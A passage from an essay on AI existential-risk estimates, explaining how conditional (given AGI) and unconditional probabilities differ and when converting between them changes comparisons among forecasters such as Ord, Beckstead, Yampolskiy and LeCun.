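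The objection is also reasonable when people need only a rough idea of the size of the risk. If there is no risk without AGI, the conditional estimate is twice the unconditional one when AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and three times as large when it has a one-in-three chance. Ord thought his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so for someone equally unsure, converting between the two matters less than the uncertainty unless they give AGI less than a one-in-three chance. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. Conversion could explain a gap that large only if LeCun thought AGI was almost impossible.

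But a factor of two or three still matters when the estimates are close together, as Ord's and Beckstead's were, or close to a threshold such as the 1% in the forum poll. Uncertainty about each number doesn't cancel this error, because mixing up the two kinds of estimate always shifts the comparison in the same direction. The conversion factor can also be much larger than three, and could be as high as 26 with the superforecasters' 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070.

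The gap between the two estimates also depends on the deadline. Someone who is 95% sure that AGI will arrive by 2100 may give it only a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. Her conditional and unconditional estimates would be almost the same for 2100 but could differ fivefold for 2030.
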